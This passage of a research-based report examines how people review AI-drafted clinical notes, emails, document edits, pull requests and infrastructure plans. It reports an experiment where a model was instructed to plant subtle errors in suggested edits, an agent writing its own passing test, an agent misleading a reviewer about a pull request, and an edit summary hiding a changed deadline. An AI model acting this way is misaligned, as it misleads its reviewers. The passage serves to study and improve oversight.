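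Whether that is a good result depends on the drafts. Other doctors, who didn't know which answers came from drafts, rated those answers as more accurate and more complete than the ones written without them. They rated 7 of the answers from drafts as harmful, compared with 14 of the others. The drafts were also nearly four times as long. Some doctors kept advice they would not have given themselves. One tells his own patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he kept a draft that allowed it after one week because it was "not completely wrong".

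According to the doctors' comments, correcting was slow because they had to find the right place for a new sentence and match it to the polished style around it, and a point they had removed might come up again two lines later. Giving the model instructions avoided some of this but took 85.3 seconds for each answer that needed changes. In five cases the model did the wrong thing, such as deleting the second sentence when asked to delete the third. Instructions suited the three doctors who worked on their phones, where moving a cursor is awkward. Sharma and colleagues propose two-sentence drafts by default, with more detail if the doctor asks, and an easy way to delete everything and start again.

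Most of the live trials ran on models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing the source of each reply. The Epic drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from hospital-run systems using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected to spend less effort editing the newer drafts, though the study didn't measure editing time. Better models should raise the share of drafts that people keep, but they don't prevent drafts for messages that need no reply. If people approve more drafts unchanged, the result will depend more on whether they read them first.

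### Documents to sign

Drafts can help more with longer documents, because much of the work is gathering facts already in the record. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen physicians each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated eye patients. Eight edited drafts from a program that pulls facts from the record into a template, and nine filled in the same template by hand. The researchers also kept the unedited drafts. Specialists rated each document's quality from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it.

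| Average quality | Reviewed draft | Written unaided | Unreviewed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Of the three methods, the reviewed drafts were rated highest and the raw drafts lowest, so the physicians were clearly correcting them. But in the main analysis, the reviewed drafts' advantage over unaided writing was statistically significant only for the referral letters. A single specialist rated each case, and the raters often guessed the method, correctly identifying 76% of the unaided summaries.

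With a draft, summaries took an estimated 59 seconds less, on a task of about seven and a half minutes, and referral letters took 53 seconds more, on a task of under three minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 17 physicians, the trial could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. The researchers think the fixed template suits a standard summary, whereas doctors like to write referral letters in their own way and so had more to change.

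Drafts may help people most by getting them started. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* covers emergency departments where software listens to the consultation and drafts the note. With the software, clinicians finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients who stayed in hospital and 6.0 hours earlier for those who went home. Clinicians who wrote notes both with and without it spent as long editing one kind as the other, so they finished earlier because they started sooner.

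How often people change a drafted document also depends on where and when they work. At three Taiwanese hospitals at the end of 2024, nurses revised between 51% and 86% of AI-drafted handover documents, depending on the hospital, month and shift (*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*). A company that wants to measure this needs to store each draft beside the version that went out. Stanford does this for patient messages, and *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) uses the first draft and the clinician's final reply from each of 246,588 message threads over three months.

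### What the person who signs takes on

Health authorities treat whoever signs a draft as its author. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analyses 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes, programs that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. Thirteen of the documents deal with scribes directly. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health states that the scribe is not responsible for the notes and that the clinician must confirm they are "true, accurate, and complete". Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to verify and validate AI-generated text before it enters the record, and New Zealand's medical council reminds doctors that AI is no substitute for clinical judgement. Not all of these documents have legal force, but none lets a clinician blame the software for an error in a signed note.

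Some authorities also set requirements for the software. Ontario's privacy commissioner wants it to flag text that nobody has reviewed and to block disclosure of that text until someone has. Manitoba's health service wants notes to carry a label naming the program that generated them. These rules are easier to check than how carefully a clinician reads a note, because an inspector can test whether the software blocks an unreviewed one.

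Almost none of the guidance explains how to review a draft or how long the review should take. Atiku's phrase "drafting fiction" refers to this gap, in which authorities count AI text as a mere draft until a clinician approves it but don't specify the checking that would make the approval meaningful. Checking takes considerable work. Australian guidance warns of invented diagnoses, missing or added treatment steps, and mix-ups between "medication" and "mediation". Testers in south-west England found errors in the summaries of every product they tried, and each product's accuracy changed as its supplier updated it, so clinicians can't rely on what they have learned about where it goes wrong. *For the record*, a review of studies on drafted notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, and that omissions were particularly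 hard to spot. Atiku recommends that authorities define a reasonable standard of checking and that employers set aside time for it.

A signature can also overstate how much the signer did. At San Diego, the software added a default line to replies that began as drafts, telling the patient that a named doctor had reviewed and edited the automatic text. It added the line whether the doctor had rewritten the reply or changed one word. Such a line shows patients where the text came from, but it isn't evidence that the doctor reviewed it.

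### What email and office assistants do by default

In 2026, the main assistants in ordinary office software write emails mostly on request and leave the sending to the user. Gmail's "Help me write" produces a draft, which the user can revise by typing an instruction, such as to add a deadline. Users can also undo and redo these revisions, according to Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026). Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail* describes suggested replies that appear unasked at the bottom of a thread, where the user can pick one if it fits. The user can ignore an unwanted suggestion at a glance, without having to dismiss it.

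Microsoft's Copilot similarly opens a form in its chat when a user asks for an email, and the user can edit the text, change the recipients and send from there. itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reproduces Microsoft's notice, gives May 2026 as the start of the desktop release, with the feature on by default. On phones, according to Microsoft's notice for the mobile version, the user can read the draft in the chat but opens it in Outlook to edit and send it. Sending from the chat is quicker, but opening Outlook gives the user a second look at the address.

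Copilot treats changes to the mailbox differently. It archives, deletes or moves messages as soon as a user tells it to, according to Microsoft's guide to email triage. There is little reason to propose these changes first, because the user has asked for them, no outsider sees them, and Outlook normally keeps deleted mail in a folder for a while. The risk comes from loose instructions, since someone who asks Copilot to delete old newsletters may not notice that it has also deleted a receipt.

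CMOtech reports that an early-access version of Copilot in Outlook finds messages that need a response and, without being asked, prepares follow-up drafts for the user to review or change. Unlike the New York system, it tries to pick out the messages worth answering. Cowork, a related product, can send, reply to and forward emails as well as save drafts, according to Microsoft documentation cited in VPNCentral's *Microsoft turns Copilot in Outlook into an agent*. A company that wants a person to approve every outgoing email therefore has to check the settings of each product, even when they all carry the Copilot name.

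## Suggested edits and tracked changes

A drafted email is new text, so the account manager can judge it only against what they already know. When an agent changes an existing document, such as a contract or a help page, the reviewer can compare the new text with the old. Word processors could show this comparison long before language models existed, usually under the name of tracked changes.

When someone edits with tracking on, the program keeps the original text and records each insertion and deletion as a separate mark, with the editor's name. Added words appear in a different colour, and deleted words stay on the page with a line through them. Google Docs calls this suggesting mode. According to Google's help page, the original text doesn't change until the document's owner approves the suggestions. The owner can accept or reject suggestions one at a time or all at once, and can preview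 the document with or without them. The marks are kept when a document is converted between Google Docs and Word.

People who have permission only to comment on a document can still suggest edits to it. An agent with that level of access could propose changes but not apply them.

### Why AI writing tools adopted it

A chatbot asked to improve a document usually returns a complete new version, and the author has to work out what changed. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 64 US office workers and found that 80% used chatbots for editing. Most copied parts of the new version into their own document by hand, but 17% used the whole version unchanged.

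The researchers then built InkSync, an editor that shows the model's changes as marks inside the document, with "accept" and "dismiss" options. In a test with 52 people who had to correct and customise emails, those with marks in the document made changes fastest, while those with a chatbot in a separate panel were slower than those with no AI.

A tool can also edit the document directly, without marking its changes. *Semantic Commit* (2025) compared Canvas, which worked this way, with a tool that made users review each conflict before confirming a change. Eight participants said they had doubts about letting Canvas change a document, and participants felt more in control with the tool that required review.

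### What Google Docs and Word do now

According to Google, its assistant Gemini puts suggestions directly into the document, where the user can accept them one at a time or all at once. For refining a selected passage, Google's instructions mention only "Accept all" and "Reject all". 9to5Google (2026) reports that the suggestions stay private until the user approves them, so colleagues in the same document don't see unchecked text.

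Copilot in Word edits the document directly. Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* explains that the changes appear as tracked changes only if tracking is on. Otherwise, the user has to rely on undo and earlier versions. But when Copilot draws on the user's work data to edit a shared document, it first shows a preview in the chat and waits for confirmation, so that private information doesn't reach colleagues by accident.

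Microsoft's pages conflict on whether Copilot can turn tracking on. According to the help page, it can't, but *Copilot in Word*, Microsoft's April announcement (Hendrich, 2026), includes a sample prompt that asks it to. A notice from Microsoft (2026) dates the general release of Copilot's support for tracked changes to early June. The help page may describe an older version. For anyone who needs the marks, it is safer to turn tracking on before asking for an edit.

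According to Anthropic, Claude for Word has a suggested edits mode that shows its changes as tracked revisions in Word's review pane. The same request can therefore produce either a proposal or a change that has already taken effect, depending on the mode.

### One paragraph with eight edits

Suppose the account manager asks an agent to polish a paragraph on the company's help page. The contract gives customers 60 days to dispute an invoice. The agent suggests eight edits, shown here with deleted words crossed out and added words in bold:

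> When you add a user ~~in the middle of a month~~ **mid-month**, we charge ~~for only~~ **only for** the days that remain. The charge ~~will appear~~ **appears** on your next invoice. If you ~~beleive~~ **believe** that an invoice is wrong, please ~~get in touch with~~ **contact** us within ~~60 days of the date that appears on it~~ **30 days of the invoice date**. We look ~~in to~~ **into** every report and reply ~~back~~ by email.

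Seven of the eight edits are harmless. The sixth shortens a clumsy phrase but also cuts the deadline in half. A customer who complains on day 45 would find that the help page contradicts the contract.

Anyone who reads the marks can see that the number changed, but it sits inside a longer replacement that looks like another trim. A finer comparison would leave "days of the" unmarked and show 60 and 30 side by side. A sentence-level display would cross out all 24 words of the old sentence and print 18 new ones, and the reader would have to find the number among them.

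A clean rewrite hides the change completely:

> When you add a user mid-month, we charge only for the days that remain. The charge appears on your next invoice. If you think an invoice is wrong, please contact us within 30 days of its date. We look into every report and reply by email.

Nothing here looks wrong, because 30 days is a common deadline. To notice the change, the account manager would have to remember the old figure or check the old text.

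A summary may make matters worse. "Corrected spelling and shortened wordy phrases" is true of nearly everything the agent did, and it gives the account manager a reason not to check. A more useful summary would list every number, date and name that differs between the two versions. An ordinary program can produce this list without relying on the model to notice its own mistake.

A model asked only to fix grammar can reverse a writer's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, with several kinds of editing instruction. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". After an edit that was supposed to fix only grammar, the sentence claimed that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The models were small, but they had an expert's feedback on each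 essay, which the researchers say helps keep the edited essays from all drifting the same way.

Word-level marks would show that reversal as a few swapped words, each of which could look like a minor style edit. The reviewer has to read the whole new sentence as well as the marks.

### How much text one edit should cover

For each InkSync edit, the model must supply the exact words to replace, the replacement, and a label stating whether the edit adds new information. If those words aren't in the document, the program discards the edit. Otherwise it compares the two word by word and marks the differences. If the author has since changed the passage, the suggestion expires, so nobody can approve an edit to text that no longer exists.

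Laban and colleagues told the model to prefer several small edits to one rewritten paragraph, but to include enough context for each edit to make sense. A correction to "a trip too Paris" should show "trip too Paris" changing to "trip to Paris", since "too" changing to "to" is hard to read on its own.

Very small marks can also be hard to understand. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 314 sections of AI-drafted medical notes with the versions that clinicians signed. A word-level comparison found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which the researchers had to group into 713 units to make sense of them. Each unit was made of the fewest whole sentences that contained a change. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026) similarly contrasts matching strings, which picks out surface changes, with matching longer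 spans of text, which shows what the editor added, removed or replaced.

For the help page, a good compromise is to mark single words but show the full sentence around them. The sixth edit should be two edits, so that the account manager can accept "the invoice date" and reject "30". (How much one approval should cover in general is a larger question, for a later section.)

### Whether reviewers catch the bad edits

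Laban and colleagues tested whether people catch errors in suggested edits by having 35 people customise emails for a fictional travel agency. In about half of its replies, the model followed hidden instructions to add subtle factual errors. With only accept and dismiss buttons, people kept 23.4% of the inaccurate edits out of their emails.

InkSync then added a warning to any edit that introduced new information, and a "verify" button that suggested web searches. With these, people stopped 43.5% of the inaccurate edits, and a check took 44 seconds on average. When someone also audited the finished email, with all the AI's text highlighted, the two stages together caught 73%. People seem to have done the task without warnings first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The study also planted far more errors than a reviewer would normally see, which probably kept people alert.

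A newer experiment in a university course had similar results. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students wrote a short research proposal and then each received eight AI suggestions, four sound and four flawed. The flaws were a made-up theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, a wrong interpretation of possible results, and an unsuitable structure. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, half only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the other half also had to write a reason for each decision.

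| | Accept or reject | With a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

The catch rate rose from 35% to 59%, and the students didn't become more suspicious of good advice. The difference in the last row could be chance (p = 0.068). Many of the reasons had little substance. Some students wrote only "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary".

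Writing reasons also took time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for the eight decisions was about 120 seconds without reasons and 297 seconds with them. In those roughly three extra minutes, each student stopped about one more flawed suggestion. If only one suggestion in eight had been flawed, as on the help page, the same improvement would have taken about twelve minutes for each additional error stopped, which is worthwhile for a contract but hard to justify for a newsletter.

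Showing edits clearly doesn't guarantee that people will review them carefully. *TreeWriter* (2026) describes a writing tool that shows the original text beside a marked-up version before applying any change. Twelve people used both this tool and Google Docs with Gemini. They rated their control over edits higher with TreeWriter (5.0 out of 7) than with Google Docs (3.75), but many said they often accepted suggestions without looking closely.

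Explaining how the AI works may not help either. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested sentences with planted language errors. Those who had watched a video on how the system worked found it easier to use than those who had learned only how to operate it, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The eight-person pilot had the opposite result, so the effect may not be reliable.

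### Reasons, groups and "accept all"

Some tools attach a reason to each edit. *PaperDebugger* (2025), an assistant for academic writing, shows one with its before-and-after comparison. A reason helps if the reviewer can check it. If the agent were required to cite the contract clause behind any change to a deadline, it would have to find the clause, and the account manager could open it. A general reason such as "improves clarity" mostly just promotes the edit. In Tao's experiment, students who accepted the unsuitable structure often repeated the benefits the agent had claimed for it, such as better flow, without asking whether the structure suited their proposal.

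Grouping edits by kind lets the reviewer spend time on the edits where mistakes matter. InkSync underlines spelling fixes and changes of tone in different styles, and the author can hide either kind. On the help page, the account manager could accept the spelling and wording edits together and review separately any edit that changes a number, a name or a condition.

This depends on correct labels. Laban and colleagues checked 200 InkSync edits and agreed with 97.5% of the model's labels for new information. But a model that accidentally changes 60 to 30 might well label the edit as a style change, which is another reason to have an ordinary program compare the numbers.

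Removing the "accept all" button seems to do little by itself to stop people approving edits unread. Tao and colleagues let a third group of 62 students first choose to accept everything, reject everything or accept some. In that group 32.3% accepted everything, about the same share as among the students who had to click eight times. Limiting the button to the group of spelling edits would at least keep people from using it to accept a change to the deadline.

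### Where the marks stop helping

Tracked changes work best when the text stays in place. If the agent moves the deadline sentence to the top of the page and also changes 60 to 30, a simple comparison shows one sentence deleted and another inserted, with no separate mark for the new number. The agent can avoid this by first proposing the new order with the wording unchanged, then proposing the word edits after the new order is approved.

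Models also make more errors in this kind of work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on long chains of edits in 52 fields, from accounting to sheet music. Each edit was paired with an instruction to reverse it, so a perfect model would have ended up with the original document. After 20 steps, the three best models had lost or corrupted a quarter of the content on average. About 80% of the damage across all the models came from occasional large failures, in which a document lost at least a tenth of its score in one edit and its reversal. Splitting, merging or sorting a document went worse than local edits, at least for GPT 5.2, the only model the researchers analysed this way.

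Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes the experiment as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and notes that products can add their own checks. Even so, tracked changes are worst at displaying the edits most likely to go badly wrong.

Too many marks make a page hard to read, so the reviewer switches to the preview without marks and is back to reading a clean rewrite. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) proposes a "semantic diff", which shows the operation behind a set of changes. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user checks the formula. The paper suggests doing the same for documents by showing the rhetorical move behind an edit, but the analogy is weak because a formula determines what goes into every cell, whereas "make this paragraph more concise" doesn't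 determine whether the new text says 60 days or 30.

Microsoft suggests asking Copilot for a short summary of all the unresolved changes in a document. The summary can help a reviewer decide where to start, but it can leave out the deadline, as the agent's first summary did.

An agent can also propose less. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) describes an interface that highlights places worth editing, offers a one-word hint when the writer points at them, and leaves the writer to make the change. This is slower than clicking "accept", but the deadline would change only if the account manager typed "30" themselves.

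## Pull requests and staged changes

Tracked changes show a reviewer what an agent did to one document. Reviewing software takes more than that, because a sensible-looking line in one file can break another file that the agent never touched. Programmers therefore keep a proposed version separate from the live one and test it before deciding whether to accept it. They use pull requests to do this for code.

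### From branch to merge

The billing agent's one-line fix would start on a *branch*, a parallel version of the code where edits don't affect the main version. The branch doesn't catch mistakes, but it keeps them away from customers. It isolates only the code, though, so if the agent tests its fix using the live mail server, customers will get real emails.

The agent then opens a pull request, and the hosting site shows the diff between the branch and the main version, along with the agent's description, which may not match the code. A programmer who reads the diff can catch a wrong formula, a deleted test, or six reformatted files unrelated to billing. But the diff leaves out code that stays the same. If the yearly revenue report only works when every charge is a whole number of dollars, charges for part of a month will break it, and the diff won't show the code that fails.

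Automated tests can catch that problem if one of them covers the report. Many projects run tests on every pull request to check that the program builds and gives the expected results. But the agent might add its own test, which expects a charge of $20 for the two users who joined on 16 June. That test will pass even if the contract says $40, because the agent based both the fix and the test on the same reading of the contract.

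A human reviewer can comment on particular lines, ask for changes or approve. Many agents respond to comments by adding a corrected version to the same branch. Review is the best chance to bring in facts from outside the code, such as the contract clause.

Merging combines the branch with the main version. The software stops the merge if someone else has changed the same lines, but it misses conflicts between changes to different lines, such as a colleague's new discount that also reduces charges for part of a month. Some companies put the main version into use automatically, so merging changes the invoices. Others release it as a separate step, which gives them another chance to stop a bad change before any invoices go out.

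### GitHub's rules for its own agent

GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, offers Copilot cloud agent, which prepares a code change from a written task. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, says in *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* that the agent works in an isolated environment with restricted internet access and read-only access to the repository, the project's store of code. It can save its work only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", so it can't write to the main version. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* adds that the agent can't reach any other repository.

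Copilot's cloud agent opens its pull requests as drafts, and a person has to approve them before a merge, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. The developer who asked for the change can't give that approval, because that would get around a rule that a second person must review every change. The agent also ignores comments from people who lack permission to change the code, which keeps strangers on a public project from giving it instructions.

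By default, GitHub doesn't run its automated workflows, which include the tests, on an agent's pull request until someone clicks a button to approve the run. The workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets, and a pull request can alter the workflows themselves, so running them on a bad proposal could do damage before anyone approves the change. GitHub tells reviewers to look closely at any edits to the workflow files before clicking the button. In the meantime, the agent can run tests in its own temporary environment. A repository's owners can turn off the approval requirement, which lets the workflows run on whatever the agent submits.

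These rules cover only pull requests that Copilot's cloud agent prepares. A developer can also run an agent on a laptop and submit the result as their own work. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) looked for signs of agents in 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure settings. They found 10,779 that named an agent as the author and 27,842 with signs only in the individual commits, the saved steps that make up a pull request.

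### Trying a change on a copy

Infrastructure changes need a preview because a diff can badly understate their effects. Companies often describe their servers, networks and access rights in text files, and a tool such as Terraform creates what the files describe. Barrak and colleagues note that applying a change to these files can open a network path, grant a permission or start up costly resources.

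Before applying anything, Terraform can print a plan that lists what it would create, change or destroy. Suppose the billing agent gives the invoice database a clearer name in one of these files. The diff shows one new word, but the plan may show that Terraform would delete the database and create an empty one, because Terraform treats a renamed item as new unless the files record the move.

Barrak and colleagues used a language model to label the pull requests and found that 24% of agents' additions to existing infrastructure widened access permissions. About a quarter of agents' migrations and removals might have destroyed stored data, though the researchers call that label tentative.

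A plan can still be wrong, because the cloud provider may refuse a request halfway through or the live system may change after the reviewer has read the plan. Terraform can save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, and it rejects a saved plan that is out of date.

A database migration changes the structure or contents of stored data, and the usual safeguard is a trial run on a recent copy. If an agent writes a script to correct 4,000 wrong invoices and it changes 61,000 on the copy, the script is selecting invoices it shouldn't, even though it finished without an error. The trial also shows how long the script takes, and therefore how long it might hold up the billing system. Some databases allow a simpler trial, in which a programmer runs the script, inspects the result and cancels the operation before it becomes permanent. On a live database, this can block other users while the script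 runs.

A staging copy of a website is a private duplicate where people can try out a change before the public sees it. It reveals faults that are hard to see in the page's code, such as a price table that runs off the edge of a phone screen. The copy must be similar enough to the real site to show the same faults, but it must not connect to the same live services. If it uses the real payment account, for example, a test order charges a real card.

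In each case, the agent can have broad rights on the copy and none on the original. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that help run networks and cloud services, and separates the right to draft a change from the right to apply it. In its example, an agent proposes a fix for a service that has slowed down after an update. The fix goes through automatic checks, then is applied to a small part of the system, and is rolled back if certain conditions are met. The survey finds fairly strong evidence for agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change settings.

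### How often anyone reviews agents' pull requests

Much of the evidence on review comes from AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 GitHub pull requests that five coding agents had produced by 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). Codex came out in May 2025, so the subset largely shows how people used one tool in its first few months.

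Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61.4% of the 33,596. Of those that did have a review, 58.8% had only AI reviewers. The researchers then compared agents' and people's pull requests within the repositories that had both. As shares of all pull requests in each group, their counts come to:

| | Agents' pull requests, all popular repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | People's pull requests, shared repositories |
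|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewers | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only human reviewers | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

A pull request with no recorded review may still have been read. A maintainer (someone who looks after a project) can read a diff, find nothing to say and merge it, and Duma and colleagues count that as no review. The developer who asked for the change may also have read the code before the pull request existed. But people can comment without reading the code carefully. "LGTM", short for "looks good to me", counts as human review in this study, and 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a formatting error.

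Merge times don't settle the question either. The AIDev team's first paper, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), reports that accepted Codex pull requests were merged a median of 18 minutes after opening, compared with 3.9 hours for those written by people. A programmer can read a short diff in that time, but the data can't show whether anyone did.

Within the shared repositories, agents' pull requests had a recorded review slightly more often than people's (71.1% against 65.5%), so the 61.4% doesn't necessarily mean that people approve agents' work without checking it. The overall review rate is low because of the remaining repositories, where about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. The AIDev team drew its sample of human pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, so the shared repositories are better known and probably have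 more people and review software available. A lone developer who merges a change written by Codex has no colleague to comment on it. Comparing all agents' pull requests with people's therefore partly compares small projects with large ones.

In the shared repositories, people visibly took part in about 30% of agents' pull requests and about 30% of people's. However, review by people alone, with no AI reviewer, was much less common for agents' pull requests.

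Heavy users of agents can distort the averages in a similar way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research projects and counted only formal reviews by a person other than the author. The share of pull requests with such a review was lower for those written with AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among the heaviest users of agents, the review rate was below 30%.

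Whether agents' changes get more independent review than people's can also depend on who counts as a reviewer. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

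Agarwal and colleagues also found that, in their data, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for pull requests written by people. AIDev's subset ends in July 2025, so it probably covers the period when people reviewed agents' work least.

### Why acceptance rates disagree

Studies also disagree about how many of agents' pull requests people accept. In the first AIDev paper, maintainers merged 76.8% of people's pull requests, 65.3% of Codex's, 48.9% of Devin's and 38.2% of Copilot's. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 6,774 of 11,048 agent pull requests (61.3%) were merged. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) uses an AIDev table of both people's and agents' pull requests to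 train prediction models, and 91.8% of those were merged.

Some of the disagreement comes from how studies treat undecided pull requests. In the first AIDev paper, nearly 30% of Copilot's pull requests were neither merged nor rejected. Leaving out undecided pull requests raises Copilot's acceptance rate from 38.2% to 54.3%, Codex's from 65.3% to 75.4% and people's from 76.8% to 82.7%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* counts only closed pull requests, while *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports open ones as a separate group.

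Whether agent-assisted or human pull requests are merged more often can depend on which projects are compared. In the infrastructure study by Barrak and colleagues, maintainers merged 87.4% of the pull requests whose only sign of agent use was in the commits, and 78.9% of people's. Within the same repositories, though, they merged the agent-assisted ones 4.0 percentage points less often, after adjustment for size, tool and month. Developers were using agents mostly in projects with higher merge rates. Maintainers merged 86.2% of people's pull requests in repositories with such agent use and 75.6% elsewhere.

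Merge rates also vary with the account that submits the change. Barrak and colleagues found that maintainers merged 86.6% of Copilot's work when a developer submitted it and 70.3% when the agent opened the pull request itself. For Anthropic's Claude, the two rates were almost the same. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 AIDev pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes had the strongest association with whether people merged them.

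*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) traces much of the difference in merge rates between agents and people to the approval step. It compares 247 agent and 128 human pull requests that fixed performance problems, from repositories that had both. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' fixes and 53% of the people's. Once approved, the two groups' fixes were merged at nearly equal rates, 95% and 96%. Without approval, 61% of the people's fixes were still merged, mostly by their own authors, compared with only 12% of the agents'. The overall merge rates work out to about 41% for agents and 80% for people. More than half of that gap comes from changes that nobody other than the author had approved. In one project, the same deletion of code was merged under a human author's name but stalled under a bot's.

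A rejected pull request isn't necessarily a bad one. Barrak and colleagues examined 60 refused agent pull requests for upgrades, documentation and tests, the categories where agents' pull requests were accepted least often. They found no reason for 27 of the closures, and newer pull requests had replaced another 12. Only 6 were closed after objections to the approach or failed checks. A company therefore can't use its rejection rate to measure what share of bad proposals its reviewers catch, because many rejected proposals had nothing wrong with them and some flawed ones were merged.

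### What reviewers point to

When people do comment on agents' code, the discussions last slightly longer than those about human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 conversations about particular blocks of changed code in 300 projects. Human reviewers' conversations about AI-written code had 11.8% more rounds than the baseline of 1.76 for human-written code, or about one extra round in every five conversations.

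The count includes the agent's replies, so some of the extra rounds take the reviewer little effort. Others waste the reviewer's time. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate pull request, and the reviewer learned that the agent couldn't create one only after asking where the pull request was.

In 47.6% of conversations about human-written code, a related change followed without further discussion and stayed in the merged code, compared with 17.5% of conversations about AI-written code.

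Reviewers also comment differently on agents' code. Questions meant to understand a change made up 31% of human reviewers' opening comments on people's code and 17% on agents' code. Suggestions with no question or criticism attached made up 11.7% and 32.6%, respectively. A reviewer who mostly gives an agent instructions may learn less about how the program works.

Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests in AIDev. The model's labels matched a human annotator's on 79% of a test sample. The largest group of comments, 38.5%, concerned whether the code did the right thing. Another 14% asked for simpler or less redundant code, 11.4% concerned documentation, 10.3% concerned style, and 10% asked the agent to undo something. Security accounted for 2.9% of comments,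 but it was the main theme in 5.6% of rejected pull requests and 3.1% of accepted ones. Documentation was more often the main theme in accepted pull requests than in rejected ones, perhaps because reviewers polish a change only after deciding that it basically works.

These themes don't necessarily show what people care about, because some of the comments may come from AI reviewers. Haider and Zimmermann don't mention removing such comments, and Duma and colleagues found that AI wrote 72% of the 39,122 comments they counted on AIDev's agent pull requests. According to Zhong and colleagues, more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments concern defects or improvements to the code, while people also ask questions and explain how the project works.

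Some of that project knowledge concerns code the agent never touched. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named something that already existed elsewhere in the repository. The count excluded comments from bots and from the pull requests' own authors. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many such references. In one case, an agent rewrote documentation about evaluating data, and a reviewer pointed to a more commonly used function in a file outside the change. The odds of such a comment were about 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. People's pull requests showed a similar pattern. In the billing case, a reviewer might know that the program already has a function for charging part of a month, which the diff wouldn't show because the agent's fix doesn't use it.

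## Plans approved before execution

A pull request gives the reviewer finished work to inspect, so if the agent misunderstood the task, nobody finds out until the work is done. With a plan, the reviewer decides before the work starts. If the billing agent finds 4,000 wrong invoices, it can describe the corrections before making any, and the account manager can object while the plan is still easy to change.

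### How plan mode works

*Plan mode* is a setting in which an agent may read and plan but needs approval of its plan before it changes anything.

The agent first investigates without editing anything. The billing agent searches the invoices, reads the billing program and the contract, and counts the affected customers. It then writes a plan, which the user approves, edits, or sends back with comments for the agent to revise. After approval, the agent can make changes again and starts work.

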